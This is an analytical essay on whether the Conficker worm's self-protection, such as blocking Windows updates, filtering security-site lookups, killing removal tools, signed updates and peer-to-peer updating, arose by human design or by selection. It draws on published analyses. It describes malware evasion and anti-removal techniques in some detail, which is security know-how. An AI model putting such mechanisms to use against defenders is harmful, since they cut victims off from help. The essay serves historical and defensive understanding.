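# Designed or selected: where the self-protection of computer worms such as Conficker comes from

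## What would count as design, and what as selection?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without needing to attach to another file. Many worms also have some form of self-protection, meaning any trait that makes a program harder to detect, remove, replace or cut off from its operators. A famous example is Conficker, which appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reports that the worm's third major version disabled the Windows services that deliver security patches, so an infected machine could no longer download them by itself.

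Conficker had no mind and wanted nothing, though a program that protects itself looks as if it wants to survive. The essay *Viruses Are Good for You* describes a virus, biological or electronic, as following "its own agenda of survival and reproduction". The two possible explanations considered here for Conficker's self-protection are design and selection.

A worm's ability to block updates could come from an author's foresight or from selection among copies. An author may have expected Microsoft to release a fix and written the blocking code beforehand, or seen the fix and added the code afterwards. Selection could produce the same ability without anyone planning it. If copies of a worm differed and some happened to interfere with updates, those copies would stay on their machines longer and leave more copies, until most of the worms in circulation interfered with updates. Biologists explain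 a moth's camouflage in the same way. From here on, design means a change whose author foresees what it will do, and selection means the spread of a heritable trait because the copies that carry it leave more copies than those that do not.

A worm may look the same whether its defences were designed or selected. In *Viruses of the Mind*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1991) wrote that computer viruses evolved only "in the same weak sense as cars or aeroplanes", with each model a modification of the last. He added that it might make little difference to their eventual performance whether natural selection or human designers steered them, since either would make them better at concealment. If he is right, how well a worm defends itself cannot settle the question, and the evidence has to come from the worm's history. The word "evolved" is no guide either, because security writers use it freely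 for the work of programmers. Chen and Robert, in *The Evolution of Viruses and Worms*, say that these programs "have evolved through a continuous series of innovations", meaning innovations made by people.

### Viruses, variants and botnets

A computer virus, strictly speaking, spreads by inserting copies of itself into other files or documents. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) distinguishes viruses from worms, which run independently and leave other programs unchanged. People commonly call both viruses. Most early writing on whether such programs evolve is about viruses in the strict sense, but nearly all of the reasoning also applies to worms.

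A variant is a version of a malicious program that differs from its relatives, sometimes only slightly. Spafford knew of viruses with more than a dozen variants, some only two or three instructions apart.

*Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a botnet as a network of infected machines that a criminal can manage remotely. Botnets make it harder to tell where a trait came from, because the operators can replace the program on machines they already control. A new trait can then appear on many machines within days without any copy having reproduced more than another.

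### What selection needs

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. In 1978 Lewontin restated the third principle more simply, saying that the variation is in some way heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Selection*). The later wording suits malware better, since questions about malware are usually about one particular trait.

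Neither wording mentions genes, so programs could in principle qualify. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, a paper on whether malware could evolve without human help, name the requirements as replication, variation and differential fitness. For a worm or a virus they come to this:

1. The program makes copies of itself (replication).
2. The copies differ, and each passes its differences on to the copies that it makes (heritable variation).
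3. Because of those differences, some copies leave more copies than others (differential success).

Every worm replicates, but replication alone does not make worms evolve. If a worm copies itself perfectly onto a million machines, whatever removes one copy can remove them all, and there are no differences for selection to act on. This is the normal situation, because computers copy files very accurately. Some copies will still do better than others. For example, one that lands on a busy university server will reach more machines than one that lands on a laptop in a drawer. But its offspring do not inherit the server, so the advantage does not build up over the generations.

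Many viruses vary only in how their code looks. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this cosmetic variation "cryptic", as distinct from functional variation, which changes what the program does. Cosmetic changes can still help a virus spread, because many scanners look for known patterns of bytes and a changed copy may get past them. Their paper itself reports a virus whose accidentally damaged copy escaped most scanners while replicating as before. They therefore go too far in arguing that without functional variation "differential fitness will never be realized", on the grounds that a defence aimed at the program's behaviour works equally well against every version.

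Selection can shape a disguise only if copies pass it on. Polymorphic viruses, which scramble their own code at each infection, mostly don't. Each new copy gets a new disguise, so one that happens to evade detection disappears with the copy that had it. The descendants do inherit the scrambling code, which a programmer wrote.

A trait may not spread even if its carriers do better and offspring tend to resemble their parents. The encyclopedia gives an argument for this by the philosopher Samir Okasha, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose there are four copies of a worm, two that block updates and two that do not. One blocker leaves ten copies, but faulty copying leaves all ten unable to block. The other blocker leaves one copy, which does block. The other two worms each leave two copies that do not block. Blockers have left more copies on average (5.5 against 2), and only a blocker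 has produced a blocking copy, so both links that selection needs seem to be in place. Yet the trait has fallen from two copies in four to one in fifteen.

Okasha therefore asks for something stricter, a positive covariance between the number of offspring a parent leaves and the average character of those offspring. The parents that leave the most offspring must be the ones whose offspring carry the trait. Here the covariance is negative. For malware, a count of infections is weak evidence of selection unless we also know that the copies that spread most passed the trait on.

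### Four ways to arrive at a worm that is hard to remove

Design and selection can mix, and four invented programs show how.

A worm's self-protection is clearly designed if, for example, its programmer reads that the maker of an operating system will release a removal tool on Tuesday and on Monday adds a component that blocks the download. The component exists because she foresaw the tool, and it works from the first copy onwards.

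Another programmer has no idea which disguise will fool the scanners. He makes forty versions, watches which of them last, drops thirty-eight and builds his next release on the other two. He found those two partly by trial and error, but he made all forty and chose which to keep, much as a pigeon breeder chooses birds. Darwin used breeders as his model for what nature does with no one choosing. This programmer does choose, so his method, which could be called trial and choice, is closer to breeding than to natural selection.

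In another hypothetical case, hobbyists pass around a worm's file. One changes the on-screen message, another changes the file name, and a third makes a clumsy alteration that happens to slow the copying. None of them tracks the results. Three years later only the slow variant is left, because the fast ones clogged networks and administrators removed them. This kind of pressure is real. Dawkins noted that a virus that copies itself too prolifically within one computer is soon detected. People made every variant in this case, but selection determined which one survived. Selection can act on variants whether they arise by chance or by human design. Dawkins allowed for both when he wrote about ideas that spread from mind to mind. In Ars Electronica's *Mind Viruses*, he describes the better spreaders among new "mutants" becoming more numerous, where the mutants are "either random or designed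 by humans".

Last, a virus that lives in documents shows a joke on the screen whenever someone opens one. A disk fault damages the part that shows the joke in one copy and leaves the rest working. People who receive that copy notice nothing and pass it on, and its descendants come to outnumber copies of the original. Somebody wrote the virus, but nobody wrote or chose its new stealth, which arose by accident and spread by selection.

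Dawkins (2006) recalls in *The Selfish Gene* that when he wrote the first edition, he expected any harmful program to arise from a spontaneous error in copying a legitimate one, and thought this unlikely. Malicious programmers then wrote such programs on purpose.

Programs have evolved through copying errors in the laboratory. The biologist Thomas Ray let self-copying programs mutate and compete inside a computer, and reported that they improved the efficiency of their algorithms by a factor of 5.75 in a few hours. Researchers build special environments for such experiments, with small instruction sets in which many random changes still leave a working program. Random changes are far more likely to break ordinary software.

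### Three tests

Real malware comes without such a story attached, so each case in the following sections has to face three questions.

A large new component that works is a sign that a programmer changed the worm. A few missing or garbled bytes in code that still runs suggest a copying error. A difference of two or three instructions between variants could have either cause, so other evidence is needed, such as the timing of the change or signs of the same programmer's work elsewhere in the program.

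It is sensible to start by assuming that programmers designed a worm's self-protection. Iliopoulos and colleagues reported that over 700,000 new malicious programs appeared in 2007 and that, as far as they knew, people had engineered all of them. Spafford examined the behaviour that makes viruses look alive, including camouflage and the way one virus, DenZuk, overwrites copies of another. He traced all of it to programmers, whom he called "the only source of change to computer viruses". He was describing the viruses known by 1994, before the macro viruses that spread through Word documents, so his claim should not be taken as a general rule.

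A change counts as design if it depended on information that no copy of the program had. Selection works only on what has already happened to copies, so it can favour a copy that got past a scanner but cannot prepare for a scanner that nobody has released yet. Porras and colleagues found that the second version of Conficker contained a hash function (a method for computing a short fingerprint of a file) that its inventor had made public only a few weeks earlier. Selection could not have put that new algorithm into the worm.

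If a change to a program needed outside knowledge, that is close to proof that an author made it. The absence of outside knowledge is much weaker evidence for selection, since authors also make simple changes. A program can also gain outside information without an author by picking up working code from another program on the same machine, so the case for an author depends partly on whether the program could have come into contact with the source.

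A change counts as selected only if it spread because its carriers did better, so showing that it became common is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the statement "different variants sometimes reproduce at different rates" leaves open whether the variation caused the difference, and whether a similar result would follow if the process ran again. Suppose that two variants are equally good at spreading and somebody happens to mail one of them to ten thousand addresses. That one will be more common, but in a rerun the other might be. Biologists call this drift. In malware, unlike in wild animals, a variant can also become common because an operator installs it everywhere. A good case for selection would show the carriers outlasting other variants in several separate places, or at least identify the obstacle that stopped the others but not the carriers.

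For the four invented programs the answers come out as follows.

| | Source of the change | Could it use outside information? | What made it common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain design | An author | Yes | The author built it into the release |
| Trial and choice | An author | Yes | The author kept what worked |
| Human variants, sorted by the network | Several people | Yes | Its carriers lasted longer |
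| Copying errors, sorted by the network | Faults in copying | Only through contact with other code | Its carriers spread further |

### Two kinds of convergence

The tests matter because people cite malware in support of a larger claim, and two ideas with similar names are easy to confuse there.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation. An agent seeking money and an agent seeking mathematical proofs both have a reason to avoid shutdown, because neither can reach its goal afterwards. The thesis, which comes up mostly in arguments about AI, is about agents that pursue goals, and it explains the similarity between them by that pursuit.

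Agentless convergence is the appearance of the same useful traits in separate lineages with no agent aiming at them. Eyes and wings are the textbook examples. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, a trait that brings a large survival advantage will evolve in one form or another in unrelated organisms in different environments.

Someone who cites worms as proof that self-protection arises with no mind behind it is claiming agentless convergence. Conficker's blocking of updates would be a clean example only if copying errors had produced the trait and it had then spread through the network. If a programmer added it because he expected a fix for the worm, then an agent did aim at self-protection, because the programmer wanted to keep control of the machines. Two unrelated worms with the same defence would then show that two programmers had faced the same problem, or that one had copied from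 the other.

Where people write the variants and conditions on the network determine which ones spread, selection would explain only why some defences are common and others rare. The defences themselves would still have human authors.

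## How did Conficker keep an infected machine from being cleaned?

Conficker got into computers through a flaw in the Windows Server service, which shares files and printers over a network. A crafted request could make the service run an attacker's program without anyone logging in. Microsoft released a fix on 23 October 2008 in bulletin MS08-067, and computers that installed updates automatically were protected. When the worm appeared about four weeks later, millions of machines still lacked the fix. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, suspect that some organisations had put off updating for fear of breaking working systems, and that many people were running pirated copies of Windows, which rarely got the fix.

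The start of the outbreak is easy to see from a network telescope, a large block of almost unused internet addresses where most traffic comes from programs looking for victims. In *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, Aben (2009) recorded at most 3,222 addresses probing for the vulnerable service in any hour before 21 November. That day, the number reached 114,911 in one hour.

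SRI International, the research institute where Porras and colleagues worked, labelled the variants A, B, B++ and C. A appeared in November 2008, B at the end of December, B++ in February 2009 and C in early March. Microsoft uses the same letters for A and B but calls SRI's B++ Conficker.C and SRI's C Conficker.D.

Porras and colleagues could not say who wrote the worm, though Conficker A contains some clues. It shut itself down on any computer with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, and from 1 December it tried to download a fake antivirus product. An installer for the same product avoided Ukraine in a similar way, perhaps because its makers lived there and did not want the local police to notice them. The keyboard check could also be a false trail. Either way, a worm that skips usable machines leaves fewer copies, so selection would work against the check.

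### Counting the infected machines

Nobody could count infected machines directly, so researchers counted internet addresses. Infected machines generated a new list of web domains every day and checked them for instructions. Researchers worked out the lists in advance, registered some of the domains and logged every address that connected. Porras and colleagues logged 10.5 million addresses but estimated the active population at under one million machines for Conficker A and under three million for Conficker B.

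One reason for the gap is that many internet providers change a customer's address from time to time, so the same machine can be counted more than once. Counting addresses can also miss machines, because a whole office may share one address. *The Downadup Codex*, a collection of analyses by the security company Symantec, which calls Conficker Downadup, reports three million addresses for Conficker A but 3.7 million different combinations of address and browser details.

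Aben compared two methods of counting Conficker infections on 25 January 2009. Domain logs gave 1.51 million addresses and the telescope gave 1.27 million, but only 580,722 appeared in both. Some of the addresses found by only one method may not have belonged to Conficker-infected machines, and Aben thought both methods could have missed a significant number of infected machines.

Each infected machine also recorded how many others it had infected and reported the number when it contacted a domain. Adding up these reports for just seven countries gives an implausible total of more than 27 million infections. Symantec points out that if antivirus software kept deleting the worm from a vulnerable machine, each new infection of that machine would add to the count. Conficker machines could also attack each other again, for a reason explained below. The number of infections a copy reported is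 therefore a poor guide to how many lasting copies it left.

### From hiding to shutting out help

Variant A mostly protected itself by hiding. Variant B, which appeared 38 days later, added most of the measures that cut an infected machine off from help. *Conficker.C* (Fitzgibbon and Wood, 2009) describes variant C as a shift from spreading to stealth and robustness.

Someone who suspects an infection will often look for new files and unfamiliar programs running in the background. Conficker A stored itself under a random name among Windows' own files and gave its file the same date as a core Windows component. It ran inside a legitimate Windows process and did not appear in the list of background services.

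B also made its file hard to open, and a virus scanner has to read a file to check it. B removed all permissions on the file except the permission to run it, then kept the file locked. Ka Chun Leung, an analyst at Symantec, infected a test machine with B and scanned it with an old version of Norton Antivirus, which reported that it could not open the file. The service that the worm had installed had already stopped, but the worm had moved into a Windows process and was holding the lock from there. When Leung released the lock, the scan worked normally. Leung found that the trick worked against a surprising number of antivirus products.

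Leder and Werner (2009) found in *Know Your Enemy* that the file names Conficker B and C used as a disguise only looked random. The worm calculated them from the computer's name, so defenders could do the same calculation and know which file to look for.

Conficker blocked infected machines from reaching security companies' websites. To reach a website, a computer first looks up the numerical address that belongs to the site's name. Antivirus programs do this constantly to fetch descriptions of new threats, and users do it when they search for a removal tool. Conficker changed the in-memory copy of the Windows code that handles lookups, so that lookups of names containing certain fragments failed. On Windows XP, the request hung until it timed out. To the user, the security companies' sites seemed to be down while the rest of the internet worked.

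*Confounded Conficker* (Tiu, 2009) gives B's blocklist, which has about sixty entries. Most are antivirus companies, such as Symantec, Sophos and Kaspersky, but the list also includes Microsoft, its update site, and general words such as "virus" and "rootkit". C's list has over a hundred entries. Porras and colleagues say in their analysis of C that every variant, including A, interfered with lookups. However, Tiu, who worked at Microsoft, and Symantec's analysts describe the blocking only from B onwards, and Porras and colleagues' earlier report treats interference with security software as something B added, so it is safer to date the blocking from B.

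**Disabled updates and warnings.** Windows normally downloads fixes in the background and warns the user if the firewall, antivirus program or updates are off. B disabled both functions, along with Windows Defender (Microsoft's built-in scanner) and the services that send error reports to Microsoft. C did the same and set the services never to start again. Tiu thought the worm's authors were reacting to Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which had done well against earlier malware. This guess is plausible because Microsoft distributes the tool through Windows Update.

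Symantec's table of features lists the shutdown of security services only under C, but Tiu's item-by-item list for B is better evidence. The table also seems to list website blocking as new in C, although Symantec had described it in B in January.

If updates fail, a user can still carry a removal tool over on a disc or USB stick. To block such tools, Conficker C checked the running programs once a second and shut down any whose name contained one of 23 fragments. The fragments covered Microsoft's removal tool, similar tools from Kaspersky and Trend Micro, and several Microsoft patches. One of them, "ms08-06", matches the bulletin for the flaw that Conficker had used to get in. Others belonged to general diagnostic programs such as Wireshark, which records network traffic. Porras and colleagues could identify what all but one of the fragments referred to.

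Porras and colleagues say that B already shut down a preset group of antivirus products. Symantec calls this function new in C, and Tiu does not mention it in B, so it is less certain when Conficker gained it than when the worm began disabling services. C's version was crude because it looked only at names, and Symantec advised users to rename the tool before starting it.

Conficker C disabled Windows' safe mode and deleted the restore points from before the infection. In safe mode, Windows runs only its essential parts, which often leaves malware dormant and easy to delete. A restore point is a saved copy of earlier settings that Windows can return to. Porras and colleagues say that most of C's installation routine came from earlier versions, but they don't say whether this part did.

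### The pseudo-patch

Conficker also protected infected machines from other attackers. Microsoft's patch fixed the flaw by repairing the faulty function. Conficker left the function as it was and put a filter in front of it, again only in memory. Leder and Werner found that the filter refused requests that looked like attempts to exploit the flaw and let the others through. The filter worked only while the worm was running, so a machine that was cleaned but not patched was open to attack again.

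Conficker installed the filter on every infected machine, including those that already had Microsoft's fix and had caught the worm from a USB stick or through a weak password. The filter gave the same error reply to every request it refused, while a healthy machine would sometimes have replied differently. Leder and Werner used this difference to build a scanner that finds infected computers across a network.

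An author could easily have seen the use of such a filter, because another attacker could take over the machine if Conficker left the flaw open. Attack software for the flaw was reportedly on sale for $37.80 before Conficker appeared, and two other malicious programs, Kernelbot and Wecorl, were already using the flaw in early November.

The filter made an exception for attacks by other Conficker machines. If an incoming attack matched the worm's own, the infected machine downloaded the program that the sender was offering instead of just refusing the attack. Conficker machines could therefore keep "infecting" each other, which inflated the count. The worm's authors could also pass new versions from machine to machine this way, and a check for their digital signature kept other people's programs out.

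Researchers agree that B had the exception but disagree about the other variants. Porras and colleagues describe it in every variant, in one form or another, whereas Leder and Werner found it in B but not in A or C. Symantec has some indirect evidence about A. It compared 600,000 addresses infected with B against three million infected with A and found only about 68,000 in both. More overlap would be expected if A's filter had let B in, although some would be hidden because machines change addresses.

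The filter resembles the immunity that one infection can give against another. Some viruses that live inside bacteria stop related viruses from infecting the same cell. Nobody designed them to do this, but selection can produce it because a virus that keeps its host to itself can leave more offspring. Conficker may have excluded other malware in a similar way. On the traps that SRI used to attract malware, Porras and colleagues saw activity from an older family called rbot largely disappear after Conficker A arrived, though they did not show that the filter was the cause.

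The exception for other Conficker machines is much harder to explain by selection. The bacterial viruses keep out their close relatives, but Conficker let its relatives in and kept out other programs. A copy that accepts an update is overwritten by it, so if copies had been competing to stay on their machines, selection should have favored those that refused everything. The exception instead benefited the operators, who could use it to replace the program on machines they already controlled.

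The timing also suggests foresight. B already had the exception when it appeared at the end of December, more than three months before a later variant, E, appeared in April 2009. According to Symantec, E was probably meant to seek out machines infected with B and update them through the exception.

### Where did the lists come from?

Conficker's lists were fixed and came with the program. Leder and Werner describe the names of the blocked sites as embedded in the worm, and Porras and colleagues found the same for the 23 tools. The lists might not have needed an author if each copy had collected the names itself. In principle a program could do this as it spread, since the computers it infected might well have had Norton or Sophos installed.

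Some of the entries refer to things that did not exist when the worm was first released. Tiu says that a Microsoft analyst, Josh Phillips, coined the name "Conficker" from a web address that A contacted. B's list does not include the name, but C's lists include fragments of three of the defenders' names for the worm (Conficker, Downadup and Kido), so that removal tools named after it would fail to run. C also blocked "mtc.sri", part of the address where SRI had published its analysis of A and B on 4 February 2009, one month before C came out. The simplest explanation is that the worm's writers had read the report, or at least knew about it.

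A copy that meets a working removal tool is usually deleted before it can pass anything on. The surviving copies would be those that already had the right fragment before the tool arrived. This weakens a possible argument for selection, that copies would have come into contact with the name "Conficker" when people ran removal tools on infected machines.

B and C also carried lists of address ranges that they would not attack or contact, which belonged to antivirus companies, other security firms and Microsoft. Leder and Werner could trace every range in B's list through whois, the public register of who holds which internet addresses. Some of the ranges in C's list did not show up there, but all those that they looked up in a database from the company MaxMind led to antivirus firms or Microsoft. Leder and Werner suggest that the worm's writers used whois for B and MaxMind for C. The match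 does not prove this, but the writers certainly knew of MaxMind, because A had already tried to download a different file from the company.

Selection is unlikely to have produced these address lists. When a worm attacks a security company's trap, the company gets a sample and can update its scanner. This hurts every copy of that variant, so a copy that avoided the trap would be no better off than the others. It might gain a little by not wasting time on well-patched networks, as Leder and Werner point out, but that gain seems too small to explain such a long and accurate list.

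Trial and error would also have produced different lists of names. If copying errors scrambled a piece of text inside the worm, the chance of six random letters spelling "sophos" would be about one in 309 million, and the result would help only on machines that used Sophos. Worms do not interbreed, so a lineage that found "sophos" could not combine with another that found "norton". Each lineage would have to find every name on its own, and B had about sixty of them 38 days after A appeared.

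If selection had produced the lists, the names on them would also be shorter. Conficker blocked any site whose name contained a listed fragment, so "syman" would have worked nearly as well as "symantec", and selection would not tend to complete a word once enough of it was there. Yet the lists contain "networkassociates" and "computerassociates" in full, as a person would type them. A few entries are cut short, such as "confick" and "kb958", the start of a Microsoft patch number, but a person might shorten those to catch several file names at once. If selection were responsible, one would also expect harmless, meaningless fragments, and different lists in different countries, with the locally popular antivirus products first. Tiu and Porras and colleagues each describe a single list for the variant they studied, and almost every entry on it means something.

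A simpler objection to selection as the source of C's list of tools is that C could not spread by itself. Symantec calls it more of an update than a new worm, and Porras and colleagues found that it had none of the earlier variants' ways of infecting new machines. A copy of C with a better list might have lasted longer, but it could not have made more copies of itself.

Conficker A and B could spread, and both had a fault that selection might have been expected to remove. *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran) reports that a bug in the random number generator kept the worm from trying more than a quarter of all internet addresses. A copy without the bug could have searched four times as much of the internet for victims, which is surely a bigger advantage than blocking one antivirus company's website. If copying errors had been improving Conficker,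 fixing this bug would have been a likely early improvement, but B still had it.

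## What changed in Conficker while its authors were active, and after they stopped?

Five versions of Conficker appeared between 21 November 2008 and 7 April 2009. After that its authors seem to have stopped working on it, but millions of copies kept running and many kept infecting new machines. Comparing the months when the authors were active with the years afterwards is the closest thing to an experiment that Conficker offers.

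### Rendezvous domains and signed updates

The operators of a botnet need a way to send new programs and instructions to the infected machines. Many earlier botnets used a short list of fixed web domains, which defenders could find and shut down. Conficker machines instead calculated which domains to contact. Each machine fetched the current date from a large website such as Google or Yahoo and used it to generate 250 domain names made of random-looking letters, with endings such as .com or .org. The calculation depended only on the date, so every machine with the same variant got the same list on the same day. The machines tried these names, called rendezvous domains, and if one led to a server that offered a file, they downloaded it.

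The authors could run the same calculation, register one of the 250 names and put an update there. Defenders could also work out the names in advance, but they had to hold all 250 every day to keep the authors out.

Anyone else could register a name too, so the worm checked each file's digital signature before running it. Digital signatures depend on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The worm's authors kept the private key and put the matching public key into every copy of the worm. To release an update, they computed a fingerprint of the file, transformed it with the private key and attached the result. An infected machine reversed the transformation with the public key, computed the file's fingerprint and ran the file only if the two fingerprints matched. Without the private key, it is practically impossible to make a signature that passes, so researchers who registered the domains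 could not use them to send out a program that removed the worm. Porras and colleagues found that the worm's authors lengthened the key from 1,024 bits in A to about 4,096 in B.

The signature also limits where changes to Conficker could have come from. A copy changed by accident could still infect a machine without the worm, since nothing there would check it, but it could not replace the version on a machine that already had Conficker. Any new version that arrived as an update must have come from someone with the private key.

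### Move and countermove

Most of the dates in the following table come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history funded by the US Department of Homeland Security that draws on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm. The details of the domains come from Porras and colleagues.

| Variant | First seen | Rendezvous domains per day | Top-level domains (endings) | Could it infect new machines? |
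| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | Yes |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 250, the same as B's | 8 | Yes |
| C | 4 March 2009 | 50,000, of which each machine tried 500 | 110 | No |
| E | 7 April 2009 | None reported | None reported | Yes, until it deleted itself on 3 May |

Some of the changes in B fixed problems in A. A relied on a file from the company MaxMind that matches internet addresses to countries, and it spread less well after the file moved. B carried its own copy. B also dropped A's check for a Ukrainian keyboard. Selection would have favoured this change too, but it came in the same release as the built-in MaxMind file, a new hash function and two new ways of spreading, so it would be odd to explain it separately.

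Defenders were already registering domains in December and January, at first to count infections. By late January the security company Support Intelligence was registering 500 a day, as many as A and B produced together, at its own expense. It could not do this indefinitely. In November another security company, FireEye, had tried the same thing against the Srizbi botnet, and the botnet's operators regained control after about two weeks because FireEye could not afford to continue.

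The solution was to involve the companies that run the top-level domains. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February 2009 between these companies, Microsoft, the FBI, several security researchers and Piscitello's employer, ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names. The companies agreed to block Conficker's domains, and ICANN later waived its fees for those domains. On 12 February Microsoft announced the alliance, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's authors. By that day, the group had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

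Researchers identified B++ four days later. It used the same domains as B, but the authors could also update it without them. An attack through the original Windows flaw could now deliver a web address, and B++ would download a file from that address and check its signature. The Rendon Group regards B++ as a first response to the blocking. But four days is a short time to produce such a response, and the authors may have started when the first researchers began registering domain names.

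SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) suggests that the first copies of B may have lacked the exception that let other Conficker machines through the worm's filter, and that analysts found it in a later copy. If so, the worm's authors had not planned it from the start of B, but they added it early. A Symantec analyst had described it by 22 January, before the Working Group existed.

Conficker C came out 20 days after Microsoft's announcement. A machine with C generated 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250, picked 500 of them at random and tried each once. This made updating harder for the authors as well. With B, one registered name could reach every infected machine that was online. With C, one name would reach only about 1% of them in a day, and about 100 names would reach 63%. The defenders' work grew much more, because they had 200 times as many names to block.

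The names also fell under 110 top-level domains, most of which belong to particular countries. ICANN had less than three weeks to contact the organisations that run them, and had never tried to coordinate all of them in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong. Most of the organisations cooperated, but a few wanted a court order first, and since the list changed every day, even one day's delay left a gap in the blocking. C's names could be as short as four letters, so more of them matched existing websites, and someone had to check whether these were legitimate. Piscitello concluded that this kind of blocking "does not scale".

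C also made it harder to count infections. Defenders pointed the domains they controlled at a few servers called sinkholes, which logged every machine that contacted them. C ignored a domain if it pointed to the same internet address as one it had already looked up. Porras and colleagues note that if an organisation pointed many of C's domains at one address, each infected machine would contact it only once.

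C reached its first machines on 5 March through B's rendezvous domains, although the Working Group was supposed to be blocking them. On 10 and 17 March, the group missed two more domains, and more machines received the update. The Rendon Group estimates that nearly a million machines changed to C in all. Porras and colleagues knew of no machine that changed from A to C.

Machines infected with Conficker C could also update each other directly. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes how. An infected machine tried addresses across the internet until it found another machine with C. It did not need a list of partners, because C calculated from a machine's address which ports it would be listening on. The two machines compared the version numbers of their updates, and the one with the newer update sent it to the other, which checked the signature.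 An update placed on a few machines could therefore spread to the others without any domain. The paper points out that defenders had no countermeasure comparable to registering domains. C used its rendezvous domains only if the peer-to-peer service had failed to start or had no update to share. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 domains were a distraction meant to use up their time.

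The press paid a lot of attention to 1 April, when C was due to start using its new list of domains. The next update, E, came through the peer-to-peer network about a week later (the Rendon Group dates it to 7 April, and other accounts to 1 or 9 April). It installed the spam program Waledac and a fake antivirus product that sold for $50 to $100. On 3 May E deleted itself and left C in place.

This self-deletion is good evidence of design. Selection would have worked against it, because a copy of E that failed to delete itself would have outlasted all the others. But the self-deletion would make sense if the authors were renting out the machines for a limited time, as some observers suspected.

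### Signs of authorship in the code

B adopted the hash function MD6 soon after Ron Rivest's group at MIT released it in October 2008. The group's MD6 program contained a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. The group submitted a corrected version in mid-January, and the security company Fortify publicized the error on 19 February. Porras and colleagues found the error in B. In C, which came out two weeks after Fortify's report, they found that Conficker's authors had applied the same fix as Rivest's group.

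An author must have followed the news about MD6 to make this repair. The repair is also hard to explain by selection. Porras and colleagues established that nobody could have used the error to take over a machine infected with Conficker, so copies with the repair had no advantage over copies without it.

Meanwhile, the authors did not fix the far more damaging bug in the random number generator of A and B. C's peer-to-peer search covered the whole internet, even though most of the machines it was looking for had been infected by A or B and were probably in the quarter of it that those variants could search. One explanation Porras and colleagues offer is that the authors did not know about the bug. Selection would be unlikely to remove the harmless error and leave the damaging one.

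Porras and colleagues also estimate that as little as 15% of B's code remained unchanged in C. The change from B to B++ was much smaller, with 86% of the code similar. If C had developed from B through copying errors, there should have been many intermediate forms. Researchers reported none, and C appeared only about two weeks after B++.

The part of Conficker C that handled peer-to-peer updating was written in C++, while the rest was in C, and its style was simpler. Porras and colleagues suspect that a different programmer wrote it. They believe that it was written specifically for Conficker, because it did only the one narrow job that the worm needed, although a program can in principle pick up working code from another program by accident.

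### C could not reproduce

Porras and colleagues report that C could not infect new machines, but Piscitello's table of variants lists it as able to do so through the Windows flaw, weak passwords and removable drives. The table dates C to 20 February, when Microsoft received reports of the variant that it called C and SRI called B++. The entry seems to mix features of SRI's C and B++.

Network traffic also supports Porras and colleagues. Machines with A, B or B++ constantly tried to attack others through one channel. From 5 March, SRI recorded fewer machines doing this and more sending C's peer-to-peer messages, as one would expect if B machines stopped attacking others once they had C. Porras and colleagues warned that Conficker's authors could restore the routes missing from C with a single update, and E brought back the attack on the Windows flaw for a few weeks.

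C spread because its authors installed it on machines that already had B. Its presence on nearly a million machines doesn't show whether its defences helped it, since it would have reached the same machines with worse ones. The peer-to-peer network could pass on only files the authors had signed. C also checked the size of its own file and stopped if the size was wrong, so a copy that had accidentally gained or lost a few bytes would not have run.

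C had the strongest defences of all the variants, but it could not reproduce, so it could only become rarer. The Rendon Group reports that the number of internet addresses with C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. People were cleaning machines with A and B too, but those variants kept infecting new ones. One year after the worm's release, about six million addresses still had A or B, and that number had levelled off. Other things may have contributed to C's decline, such as the scanners that could detect it from the end of March.

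### The worm without its authors

No account of Conficker describes a new version after April 2009. Why its authors went silent is unknown. Some members of the Working Group thought the publicity had scared them off, and others thought they were waiting for a buyer. Despite the defenders' efforts, the authors could still reach machines infected with Conficker C through the peer-to-peer network. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the fake antivirus business.

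Conficker A and B had everything a worm needs to keep going. They were still looking for victims and cutting infected machines off from help, while users and antivirus companies were removing them. Any new defence from this period would be a good candidate for one that arose without an author.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the Working Group's sinkhole logs to study how the number of infected machines changed from February 2009 to September 2014, concentrating on 62 countries. Their main problem was that the number of internet addresses differs from the number of machines. German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while Dutch customers could keep theirs for months, so a weekly count of addresses would greatly overstate infections in Germany. The researchers therefore counted the different addresses in each hour and averaged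 the results. This misses machines that did not contact a sinkhole in that hour, but it should still show fairly well how fast the number rose or fell. They divided the counts by the number of broadband subscribers in each country and removed the weeks with the most unusual counts, which were mostly due to sinkhole outages.

For each country, they fitted a curve in two parts:

- Before the peak: bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
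- After the peak: bots(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P))

The first formula describes growth that is fast at first and slows as it approaches a ceiling, K, with growth rate r and midpoint t₀. In the second, the number falls from its peak, H, at time t_P, by the same percentage each week, at a rate set by γ. The curves fitted well, with R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) at 0.95 or higher in every country.

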